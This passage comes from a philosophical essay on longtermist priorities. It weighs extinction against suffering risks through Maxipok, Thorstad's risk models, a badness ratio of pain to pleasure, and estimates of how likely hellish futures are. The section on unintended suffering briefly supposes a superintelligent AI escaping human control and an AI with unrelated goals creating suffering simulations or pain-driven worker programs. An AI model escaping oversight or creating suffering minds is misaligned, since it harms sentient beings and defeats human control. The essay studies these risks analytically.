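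The case includes no hells, and adding them can reverse its conclusion. Suppose 2% of surviving futures are permanent hells with a value of −5, so k is 5 and the bad share q is 0.02. A world government could make hells rarer by preventing great-power wars, or more common by giving a future tyrant total control.

| Choice | Bad share | Probability of existential catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
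| No world government | 2% | 2.98% | 0.87 |
| World government that makes hells rarer | 1% | 1% | 0.89 |
| World government with no effect on hells | 2% | 2% | 0.83 |
| World government that makes hells more common | 3% | 3% | 0.77 |

The government is now worth having if it halves the chance of hell, despite the permanent 5% loss. If it instead makes hell more likely, it lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.10. That loss barely shows under maxipok, because the probability of catastrophe rises only from 2.98% to 3%, as about one percentage point shifts from extinction to hell.

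The problem lies in the assumptions that connect Dichotomy to Maxipok. *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction, and a hell at −5 is far worse than that, so it belongs to neither cluster. A defender could widen the catastrophe cluster to include it, but the differences within that cluster would then no longer be small. Moving the future from hell to extinction would gain 5, while moving it from extinction to the good future would gain 1. Two clusters can justify Maxipok only if hells are so improbable, or so hard to influence, that these differences hardly matter. Bostrom did not claim that they are. In his reply to Beckstead, he granted that a fuller analysis would go beyond the simple concept of existential risk, and he called it obviously important to make outcomes with negative value less likely.

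### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The forum commenter who defended Maxipok as a heuristic thinks its critics attacked too strong a version of it. The critics treat Maxipok as a claim about nearly all the best actions in the most important decisions, which needs an equally strong Dichotomy to support it. The commenter finds that Dichotomy implausible from the start and doubts that Bostrom, who offered only a rule of thumb, would have endorsed it.

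The commenter proposes a weaker Dichotomy. Most potentially permanent developments that would predictably change the value of civilisation and keep it from the best outcomes would also leave the future worth less than 10% of what it could have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes. If so, permanent authoritarian control in the Strong World Government case would probably remove over 90% of the future's value instead of 5%, and Maxipok would firmly rule it out. The commenter admits that the argument depends heavily on the word "most", and accepts that an even division of the universe between good and bad users would be an exception.

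This is a good answer to the complaint that Maxipok ignores everything but extinction. It helps much less with the worst futures, because the 10% threshold puts a lock-in that leaves 5% of the possible value in the same category as one that produces a hell.

Another commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. A goal that rivals can share has practical advantages that an expected-value calculation may miss. Avoiding a universal hell could have the same advantages, because few governments would want one. However, a reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they can't agree whether to slow AI down or to press on before somebody worse develops it.

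Defending Maxipok as a heuristic gives the philanthropist a reason to keep using it for everyday decisions. She can still adopt a second rule for preventing the worst futures, because a rule of thumb doesn't have to cover everything.

### How much risk reduction is worth

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) raises a different challenge to the third premise, that catastrophe would destroy an astronomical amount of value. It examines Bostrom's example of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, which requires humanity to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction can be no more than one or two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's existential risk at 15–20%, about 100,000 times higher. A reduction in risk that looks tiny when Bostrom states it for the whole billion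 years may therefore require an enormous reduction in every century, including centuries that nobody alive can influence.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops the point with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth when r is 20% and 999 centuries' worth when r is 0.1%. Surviving the present century is worth v/r, counting that century and everything that may follow. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. A 10% cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and no reduction in this century's risk alone can be worth more than one century.

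The result changes if each century is worth more than the last. If value grows quadratically, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times v, a 10% cut is worth 4.5 present centuries when r is 20% and 49,950 when r is 0.2%. High risk makes the cut less valuable because those who survive this century will probably perish in a later one.

Background risk similarly makes practical estimates less favourable. An earlier analysis estimated, in one of three models, that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would cost $18–50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this as $7,100–20,000 if the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century. His benchmark for the best work in global health is about $100 per year of life.

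The strongest reply is that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon become very low. Suppose risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in every later century. With v constant, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 200 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Thorstad accepts that this is the best way to combine high present risk with astronomical stakes, but he thinks the evidence that risk will fall this way is weak.

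These models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. One of his reasons is that little value may remain after other catastrophes, but a hell would have large negative value. His discount still applies to hells, though. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, a civilisation would last about four more centuries on average, whether it was miserable or happy. If both face the same risk, the stakes shrink equally and k doesn't change. But a tyranny secure enough to cut its risk to 0.1% would last 999 more centuries on average, about 250 times as long as a free civilisation still facing 20%, and k would rise by the same factor.

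## How bad the worst futures could be compared with the best

A tyranny that outlasts every free civilisation raises k through duration alone. But k can also differ from 1 when the miserable future and the flourishing one are equally large and last equally long. It then depends on two factors. The efficiency ratio, e, is the suffering that the bad future gets out of each unit of resources, divided by the happiness that the good future gets out of it. The moral weight, w, is how much a unit of suffering counts against a unit of happiness. Multiplying them gives the badness ratio:

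k = e × w.

People who agree about ethics can still disagree about e, which depends largely on what minds can feel and what resources it takes to make them feel it. In the philanthropist's example, reducing extinction risk does harm once k exceeds 9. That would happen if e were 10 for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, or if e were 1 for someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily.

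### The symmetry argument

It is much easier to put a person in agony than in ecstasy, which suggests that e is well above 1. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that this may be a fact about animals rather than about minds in general. Life on Earth uses a tiny part of the Sun's energy, and nervous systems use a tiny part of that. Advanced computers could run software copies of those nervous systems far more cheaply, and a designer could then strip out everything that doesn't contribute to pleasure or pain. Shulman calls hardware that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that yields the most pain "dolorium". If H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D the pain that dolorium yields per joule, the net pleasure from settling the galaxy is roughly

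(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D).

Everything else, including all biological life, would be too small to matter.

Shulman expects by default that pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently. Both may require a mind that can reflect, remember and make decisions, but such a mind would take the same resources in either case. He concludes that people who care only about total pleasure minus total pain can be fairly optimistic. For the future to be good by their standard, it needs only moderately more hedonium (matter optimized for pleasure) than dolorium (matter optimized for pain), and quite weak benevolence might be enough to achieve that.

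In the comments under the post, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might need rarer and more orderly arrangements of matter, which take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage because damage is easy to detect where it occurs, while good things are harder to identify. An artificial mind need not be built that way. This is a good answer if pleasure depends only on what happens inside the mind. It is weaker for a mind that has goals for the outside world and accurate information about it, since such a mind can be content only if someone has arranged the world to meet those goals.

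Knutsson (2017) doubts that H = D has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One possible unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a feeling that a person can detect. But a machine built to contain as many of these differences as possible might not seem to anyone to suffer especially badly. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, defends the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If he is right, the comparison makes sense, but it still needs a unit. According to *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain*, older methods in psychology can't validly compare the pleasures and pains of different people, let alone those of people and purpose-built machines.

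Knutsson also points out that H and D are rates, like miles per hour. They could be equal even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure, as long as hedonium produced many mild pleasures and dolorium produced fewer but more intense pains. H and D also exclude the cost of developing the hardware and its software, so dolorium might be cheaper or easier to create even if it ran no more efficiently.

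Evenly balanced uncertainty about pleasure and pain doesn't justify setting k at 1 either. Suppose someone weighs happiness and suffering equally, and thinks D is as likely to be ten times H as a tenth of H. If she treats H as known, D averages 5.05 times H, and she should act as if k were about 5. If she treats D as known, H averages 5.05 times D, and she should act as if k were about 0.2. These values of k differ by a factor of about 25, even though her evidence is equally balanced in both cases.

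The equation also applies only to hardware built for the purpose, and a future may contain none. Suppose ordinary lives yield a thousandth as much happiness or misery per joule as hedonium or dolorium. Each civilisation either consists entirely of ordinary lives or spends 1% of its energy on purpose-built hardware and the rest on things that feel nothing. With H equal to D, the efficiency ratio e is then:

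| | Bad future: ordinary miserable lives | Bad future: 1% dolorium |
|---|---|---|
| Good future: ordinary happy lives | 1 | 10 |
| Good future: 1% hedonium | 0.1 | 1 |

Even if H = D, e can be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, depending on what each civilisation chooses to make. People who want a pleasant life for themselves and their neighbours may have no interest in making hedonium. A future full of such people would be very good by today's standards, but a small amount of deliberately produced agony could outweigh it.

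### Why humans feel worse pain than joy

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the usual evolutionary explanation for why the worst human pain seems more intense than the best human pleasure. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by dying within minutes, but nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time. Natural selection therefore favored making injury unbearable over making any single success ecstatic. A designer of minds wouldn't face this constraint, so other beings might feel joys at least as intense as the worst human miseries.

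Magnus Vinding examines this argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*. Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes reducing suffering, and its critics use the evolutionary story to explain away its appeal. One could reply that the possible evolutionary gains were also enormous, since a powerful man might have dozens of children. Vinding finds this unconvincing because those children come one at a time over many years, whereas a single death would prevent all the later births.

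He has more doubts about the next step, which assumes that pleasure is something positive that rewards success. Perhaps animals act mainly to get rid of cravings and discomforts, and the fear of death is the strongest of these. In that case there may be nothing better than complete contentment. Epicurus's followers similarly held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If they were right, a galaxy of hedonium would be no better than an empty one as far as experience goes, and k would have no finite value.

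Vinding adds that our ignorance of extreme experiences applies to pain as well as pleasure, since most people are far from having felt the greatest possible amount of either. He also argues that overwhelming pain seems to have helped animals survive, so it might also help future beings that have to compete with one another, including beings designed for maximum motivation. This doesn't show that D exceeds H, because competitors wouldn't be trying to produce pleasure or pain efficiently. But it gives a reason to expect e to be above 1 in futures where competition shapes minds and nobody sets out to make them happy.

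A designer might avoid the need for pain by building minds that move only between greater and lesser degrees of bliss. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik is very unsure whether such minds are possible. Even if they are, he thinks our robot descendants would be unlikely to care enough to build them.

Vinding's main objection is that even if the best possible pleasure and the worst possible pain were equally intense, it wouldn't follow that the pleasure could make up for the pain. That would need a separate argument, and he believes the pleasure never could. He quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who gives suffering priority even over happiness that is clearly more intense. In the formula, a discovery about intensity can change e without settling w.

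The evolutionary explanation can still affect w indirectly. A person may give suffering extra weight because the worst pain she can imagine is much stronger than the best pleasure she can. If so, her w already includes a difference in intensity that belongs in e, and multiplying the two would count it twice. Shulman suspects that people who had felt both extremes would put less emphasis on suffering. But this correction doesn't apply to someone like DiGiovanni, who has tried to compare experiences of equal intensity and still finds the suffering more important.

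### How much experiences vary in intensity

Nobody has measured H or D, but there is some evidence on how much human experiences differ in intensity. If the most extreme experiences are hundreds of times as intense as ordinary ones, a future with extremes on only one side will be very lopsided, as in the table above.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, propose that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. To test this, they used a 2019 survey on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses because these seemed to come from bots or people who weren't answering seriously. The other 97 respondents identified their most painful and most pleasurable experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and stated how many times as intense the most extreme experience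 was as the second most extreme.

The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure. In a cleaned sample of 77 people, the middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 5 for pain and from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure. Seven doublings multiply intensity by 128, so a few steps of this size between the mildest and strongest experiences would be enough to support the hypothesis. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each recalled 10, 100 or 1,000 pleasures. The simulated answers matched the survey better when the pleasures came from a lognormal distribution, which produces many extreme values, than when they came from a bell curve.

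The sample is small, and the answers depend on people's memory and their ability to compare feelings as ratios. About one in six people in the cleaned sample gave their second most intense experience a higher score than their most intense one. Some respondents may also have exaggerated. But asking for scores out of ten first probably reduced the ratios, because someone who has just scored two pains at 10 and 8 may feel obliged to say that the first was 1.25 times as bad as the second. More than 85% nevertheless gave a larger ratio than their scores implied.

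The survey has a more basic limitation for estimating e, because its ratios compare pains only with other pains and pleasures only with other pleasures. Someone whose two worst pains had intensities of 1,000 and 500, and whose two best pleasures had intensities of 10 and 5, would answer 2 to both questions. The matching medians are therefore not evidence that pleasure can be as intense as pain.

Personal reports suggest even greater variation. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, cites Justin Schmidt, who rated the stings of more than 80 insect species on a four-point scale. Schmidt said that a sting at one level equals about ten at the level below, so that one bullet ant sting equals a hundred honeybee stings. Dostoevsky wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt before his epileptic seizures. Taken literally, that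 makes the bliss about a hundred million times as good as ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, doubt that he would have made the trade.

Research on perception points the other way. Under Weber's law, the smallest detectable change is a constant fraction of the existing stimulus. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 needs 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. If each detectable step feels equally large, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so even a huge increase in the stimulus adds only moderately to the feeling. Berkovich and Meiran found in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws* that pleasant feelings obey Weber's law. In *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (2024), they found the same for unpleasant feelings, but only when they asked about negative feeling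 directly, and pleasant feelings then stopped obeying the law. Their participants were undergraduates without depression, and the experiments didn't study agony or ecstasy.

According to *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, Gustav Fechner thought Weber's law described how strongly people perceive a stimulus, whereas Wilhelm Wundt thought it described how they judge differences between sensations. Gómez-Emilsson favours a view close to Wundt's for pleasure and pain, on which a terrible pain can become much worse even though the sufferer has trouble telling how much worse. Differences between kinds of experience could also be larger than differences within one kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a parent for whom holding newborn twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby, though either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

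If felt intensity grew only with the logarithm of the energy used to produce it, even in designed minds, spreading the energy over many mild experiences would usually produce the largest total intensity. The future with the most suffering would then contain a huge number of mild pains and little agony. Whether that future is the worst is a moral question, because it depends on whether mild pains can together be worse than torture.

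Hypothetical choices are another kind of evidence. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. A second version replaces the gamble with three days of the best possible experience, about a 1,200th of the ten years, and neutral experience for the rest. Someone who prefers the guaranteed decade in both cases apparently doesn't think that the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as the best human ones.

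The paper concludes that the guaranteed decade is better, or at least not clearly worse, but acknowledges that this may reflect a lack of imagination. Its choices also concern only pleasure. Comparing pleasure with pain would require a matching question, such as whether three days of the worst possible torment would be worse than ten years of the worst pain one has known. If people thought so, the same method would imply a much greater range for pain than for pleasure.

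### If the good is complex and the bad is simple

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a score near zero on any one of them would leave the future with almost no value. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth only about 0.48.

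The model covers only futures with positive value. To extend it to bad futures, suppose that misery depends only on the amount of suffering, which is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose too that a perfect hell is as bad as a perfect utopia is good. The average hell then scores 0.5, which is 16 times as far from zero as the average good future. But a hell worse than 99.9% of other hells is only about twice as far from zero as a good future better than 99.9% of other good futures. The need to get five factors right therefore matters most if nobody aims for the best, because people who do can try to get all five right together.

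If the good is complex, a miserable life may take fewer resources to produce than a flourishing one, even if pleasure and pain take the same amount. Bliss without autonomy or friendship may be worth very little, whereas agony is intolerable even without humiliation, betrayal or deception. The bad isn't obviously simpler than the good, since those harms may be bad apart from the pain they cause, and a theory of what makes lives go well doesn't automatically explain what makes them go badly. But they may only make agony worse, and aren't needed to make a life terrible.

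### If hedonism is false

Shulman's argument relies on hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse. On an objective-list theory, knowledge, friendship and beauty are also good in themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such a theory might find almost nothing of value in a universe of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. Dolorium would still be terrible if the theory counts intense pain as a great evil. Repetition could widen this gap between the best and worst futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a universe of identical happy lives would lose nearly all its value if diversity matters, but the billionth identical victim of torture seems to suffer as much as the first.

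This doesn't prove that e is above 1. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is more than a thousand times as good as enjoying a sunset. If such goods can be immensely valuable and require little energy, the best futures could be better than the worst are bad.

Another theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Gwern's objection is stronger on this theory, because satisfying desires about the outside world requires putting it in order, while almost any disorder will frustrate them. A designer could avoid this problem by creating beings with desires that are easy to satisfy, but it's unclear how much those beings would gain, or how to compare their satisfaction with anyone else's. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a being that wants some wonderful life vastly more than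 it wants the best human lives of today. This being may get far more satisfaction from the wonderful life than people get from their own lives, or it may get less than people do from a good human life.

Without hedonism, the evolutionary explanation still gives a reason not to treat the human range of pain and pleasure as the limit for all minds. An extremely bad future also remains possible, as long as intense suffering is bad and more of it is worse. But H = D no longer implies that the best and worst uses of energy are equally far from zero, and weak benevolence may not be enough to make the future good.

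## How likely the very bad futures are

The main reason to expect few hellish futures is that many people want others to be happy, while very few want others to suffer as an end in itself. As technology gives people more control over the future, the future should come to look more like what they want. So even if agony takes no more resources to produce than bliss, far more people would be working towards the best futures than towards the worst.

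### Few people want misery for its own sake

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare the preferences of whoever shapes the future with the preferences we would hold after careful reflection. The two might coincide, be exact opposites, or be unrelated, with each side indifferent to what the other cares about. Exact opposition seems very unlikely because there are so many possible things to want. A paperclip-maximising AI, for example, has no particular dislike of flourishing lives.

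They also think most human preferences about others are kind. Most people would prefer humans and animals to be happy, all else equal, and societies have laws against hurting others but none against helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to hurt some powerless group and the other 95% objected, probably fewer than 5% would get to do it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect minds built purely for bliss or agony, like Shulman's hedonium and dolorium, to matter more than minds that feel things as a by-product of their work, because the purpose-built minds would produce far more feeling from the same resources. They also expect the blissful minds to get most of the resources. In one calculation, they assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to anti-altruistic ones, though they call the inputs "wild guesses".

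How much a little altruism achieves depends on how much minds designed for bliss or agony feel per unit of resources. Suppose altruists devote 1% of a civilisation's resources to blissful minds, sadists devote a fortieth as much to minds in agony, and everyone else uses the rest for industries full of mildly miserable digital workers. The bliss outweighs all the suffering only if the designed minds feel more than about 100 times as much per unit of resources as the workers do. If only a tenth of the remaining resources goes to miserable workers, the threshold falls to about ten times.

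The ratio of 40 to 1 compares resources, so it doesn't give the bad share q, the probability that a surviving civilisation turns out badly. If every future split its resources in that ratio, sadism alone wouldn't make any of them worse than extinction, assuming that bliss and agony are equally efficient and count equally. But the same average could arise if altruists controlled 40 futures out of 41 and sadists controlled the other one, which would make q about 2.4%.

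### Malevolent and fanatical rulers

Sadists could control a small share of every future or all of a few futures, depending on how concentrated power is. Suppose 1% of people are sadists who would use unlimited power to make others suffer. If everyone has an equal share of power, sadists control 1% of the resources, and the law may restrain them. If one person takes complete control, and everyone is equally likely to be that person, there is a 1% chance that the ruler is a sadist. If each sadist is ten times as likely as anyone else to take control, the chance is about 9%.

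Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, observe that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They fear that such people could do much more harm with advanced AI or whole brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain as software). They treat malevolence as a continuum, on which slight sadistic tendencies are common but only a few people would enjoy watching someone being tortured. This agrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about what most people want, but it is little reassurance if one person may end up in charge.

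Fanatics can do similar harm without being sadists. Althaus points out in *David Althaus's Shortform* that they may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a group that could include everyone who rejects their ideology. Fanaticism is a more serious problem for the optimiser argument than sadism, because fanatics can be numerous, well organised and sincerely devoted to what they think is right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes them as certain of their beliefs, extremely tribal and willing to use any means. It calls fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including the Second World War and the regimes of Stalin and Mao.

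This record is hard to turn into a probability of hell. Political and economic instability also contributed to these atrocities, and a list of mass killings mainly measures people's willingness to kill. A fanatic who exterminates his enemies everywhere leaves an empty universe, which has a value of zero on the scale used here. To create a future far below zero, he would have to keep his victims alive and use resources to make them suffer indefinitely. The Gulag and the religious idea of hell, both of which Althaus mentions, are closer precedents for this than massacres.

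### Suffering that nobody intends

The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that people are very unlikely to create large numbers of suffering AIs on purpose, but thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The first sentient AIs might be unable to communicate in language, so their makers could cause them to suffer without noticing. An AI with an unrelated goal might run simulations that contain sentient beings, or create worker programs that learn from pain the way people learn not to touch a hot plate. Agents competing for resources might harm one another even if all of them dislike suffering.

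Factory farming shows that people can cause vast suffering while pursuing something else. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, there are three to four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human. They estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. People built these farms to get meat, and most people say they care about farm animals. One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz notes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to offset any new suffering would have been badly wrong about the following century. Digital minds might get even less sympathy than animals, because they would seem stranger.

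Competition could also remove the kindness on which the optimiser argument relies. If only the agents who are best at gaining power survive, concern for others may disappear because it distracts them from that goal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that selection will favour patience over selfishness, because a patient altruist can gather resources first and spend them on others later. Tomasik accepts that some altruism might survive but doubts that it would become more influential. He says humane values have only mild control over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Patience also doesn't guarantee kindness, since an immortal dictator could be as patient as an altruist. Future generations might agree to limit competition, but they would need to do so before ruthless agents had won.

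The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Both depend on superintelligent AI, and the only other technology s-risks need is artificial sentience, which most contemporary theories of mind allow in principle. This is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks as science fiction while taking AI extinction seriously, but sharing a requirement doesn't make the two outcomes similarly likely. Even if a superintelligent AI escapes human control, an s-risk still requires that it creates sentient minds, that many of them suffer, that there are enough of them to matter on a cosmic scale, and that nothing stops it. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding given the earlier ones, only one such AI in sixteen produces an s-risk. Even then, the future could contain more happiness than suffering, so q could be lower still.

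### Deliberate, incidental and natural causes

Much of the suffering on Earth happens without malice or neglect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Many small animals die in pain soon after birth. People could spread this kind of suffering by taking wildlife to other planets or simulating it in detail.

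Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which civilisation settles space much as it is today, with its animals. The expected value is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives more weight to animals with few neurons. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person by the first method and a thousandth by the second. A hundred thousand such animals therefore count as a tenth of a person by the first method and a hundred people by the second.

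The causes of suffering differ in how far they can spread and in how much suffering they produce from the same resources:

| Cause | Examples | How far it could spread | Does it reach the extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Sadism, retribution, cruelty used as leverage | As far as the perpetrators' power | Yes, if they design minds to suffer |
| Incidental | Neglected digital workers, simulations, damage from war | Throughout a civilisation | Usually not, because the minds exist to do something else |
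| Natural | Hunger, disease, predation | One planet, unless people spread or simulate wildlife | Probably not, because animals spend most of their energy on other things |

Incidental suffering could still be very intense if pain turned out to be essential to some valuable kind of work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt this and think designers could avoid most suffering without losing much productivity. If they are right, slight concern for digital workers would be enough to prevent much of this suffering.

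Futures full of deliberate suffering can matter more than futures full of incidental suffering, even if they are much less likely. If deliberate suffering is 1,000 times as great per joule as incidental suffering, and both kinds of future use the same amount of energy, the deliberate kind contributes ten times as much expected suffering even when it is 100 times less likely.

Natural suffering also complicates the assumption that extinction has a value of zero, because wild animals would probably outlive us. Humans might one day improve these animals' lives, so even someone concerned only with suffering has a reason to want humanity to survive. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz replies that people might also spread wildlife to other planets. Even a one-in-a-million chance of spreading it to a million planets like Earth, a deliberately low estimate, adds one Earth's worth of wild animals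 in expectation, which is enough to cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering here.

### Estimates and how people reached them

One writer who studies what downside-focused views recommend estimates that civilisation is about 40 times less likely to reach a near-ideal future than to settle space but produce much less happiness. The near-ideal future spans many galaxies and contains some suffering but almost as much happiness as possible. If these are the only ways of settling space, about one in 41 civilisations that settle space comes close to the ideal.

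The writer first guessed a factor of 100, then lowered it to 40 because other people are more optimistic. The main reasons for pessimism are that there are many more ways to miss the ideal than to reach it, and that competition and coordination failures are hard to overcome. The estimate could rise to about 10% if, for example, leading countries reached a far-reaching agreement on AI or many countries banned factory farming for moral reasons.

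Most of the 40 parts are disappointing rather than hellish, and the writer thinks that futures with astronomical suffering and little or no happiness are also very rare. So the split doesn't imply that q is 40/41. Counting kinds of future is also weak evidence of how likely they are, just as the small size of a bullseye is weak evidence of how often an expert will hit it.

The same writer argues that many unlikely routes to disaster can add up to a substantial risk, and that people tend to underestimate such totals. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to a terrible future, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If all ten depend on the same event, such as a tyrant taking over the world, the combined chance could be as low as 1%. There may also be many routes to good futures, so a long list of dangers doesn't by itself make q large.

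The writer's most speculative suggestion is that the severity of suffering risks might follow a power law, as the death tolls of wars and disasters may do. The chance of suffering greater than some level x would then be proportional to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail:

- If α is 0.5, a catastrophe at least ten times as bad is about a third as likely, so each tenfold step in severity adds about three times as much expected suffering as the one before.
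- If α is 2, it is only a hundredth as likely, and each step adds a tenth as much as the one before.

Under a heavy-tailed power law, a fairly quiet record is little reassurance. A disaster that strikes once in a thousand years on average has about a 90% chance of not striking in any particular century. But we can't establish α from the record for events that have never happened, and the writer offers the model only tentatively. The curve must also end somewhere, because physical resources limit how bad things can get.

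These estimates are all judgements rather than measurements. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) sketches three distributions of the future's value, each supporting a different priority. If very bad futures have a significant probability, preventing them looks valuable. If they are very unlikely but good futures vary enormously in value, making good futures better may matter most. If both extremes are nearly impossible and extinction is likely, preventing extinction comes first. OscarD knows of no particularly strong arguments for any of these distributions and suspects that people choose between them mostly by intuition.

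### Whether survival is good in expectation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the optimiser argument to decide whether preventing extinction does more good than harm. They assume that welfare adds up across beings, that happy lives add value and miserable lives subtract it, and that we should aim for what we would want after reflection. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that share these assumptions, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. It is negative only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing bad things. They expect good futures to contain more value than bad futures contain disvalue, though they don't claim that most futures will be good. Their reason is that altruists will use resources to create value, while indifferent agents will mostly make things that are neither good nor bad.

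The suffering-focused critic disputes both the moral assumptions and the forecast. Much of the moral dispute is about w, the weight of suffering against happiness, and does not affect q. The objections to the forecast apply even to someone who weighs the two equally. More time to reflect may improve future people's values without making them good enough. Civilisations that survive will probably favour spreading life, and they may accept the suffering that comes with it. If a good future also requires many different things, while pain alone is enough to make one bad, even well-meaning people may fall far short of the best future and cause a great deal of harm.

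Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't rely much on the hope that wiser descendants will decide against settling space if it would be bad. In an invented example, they consider four equally likely combinations of moral truth and ruler. Either preventing disvalue matters most or a balanced view is right, and the future belongs either to good agents or to indifferent ones. They assign settlement these values:

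| | Indifferent agents | Good agents | Good agents who can decline to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing disvalue matters most | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| A balanced view is right | −5 | 100 | 100 |

The average is −3.75 if good agents always settle space and −1.25 if they can decline. The option to decline doesn't prevent the −100 outcome, because indifferent agents won't decline.

They put more weight on the possibility that, if humanity dies out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle space and treat its victims worse than our descendants would. This matters most to pessimists about humanity. Suppose human settlement would be bad and settlement by others x times as bad, and let p be the probability that others settle if we don't. Survival is then the lesser evil only if px is greater than 1. MacAskill and Trammell give an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the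 cosmos, so x would have to exceed 2. The critic adds that later settlers would reach less of the universe. If they reached half as much, they would have to be more than four times as bad where they did settle. Beings indifferent to our values might also create less of both suffering and happiness.

Humanity might also find suffering elsewhere and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, in which case altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing existing harm. As a share of all the resources that go to altruistic or anti-altruistic aims, this comes to

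0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 0.049.

Anti-altruists would use 1/40, or 0.025, to create new harm, so humanity would prevent about twice as much harm as it caused. The critic thinks no one should assume a ratio higher than 10 to 1, because some efforts to help would spread life and suffering. At that ratio, humanity would prevent 0.045 and cause 0.10, so it would cause more harm than it prevented. The two amounts are equal at 21 to 1. Neither version counts the suffering people cause incidentally when they use resources for themselves, although the Center on Long-Term Risk considers accidents and conflict much more likely causes than evil intent.

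Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count side benefits of preventing extinction, such as international cooperation, which could make a bad future less likely if humanity survives. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, however, give reasons why the expected value of reducing extinction risk could be negative. The Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing extinction risk reduction assumes that human survival and expansion are highly positive, not just positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave open whether it should be a priority, because the answer depends on the projects available.

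### What different bad shares imply

No study has established the value of q, so the table shows how the results change across low, middle and high values chosen for illustration. The second column comes from the break-even condition, under which survival is worth having only if k, the badness ratio, is below (1 − q)/q. The third compares preventing extinction with turning bad futures into good ones. It assumes that the chance of extinction is 20% and that the same spending cuts either risk by the same proportion. Under these assumptions, improving bad futures is better when k is greater than 0.20/q − 1.

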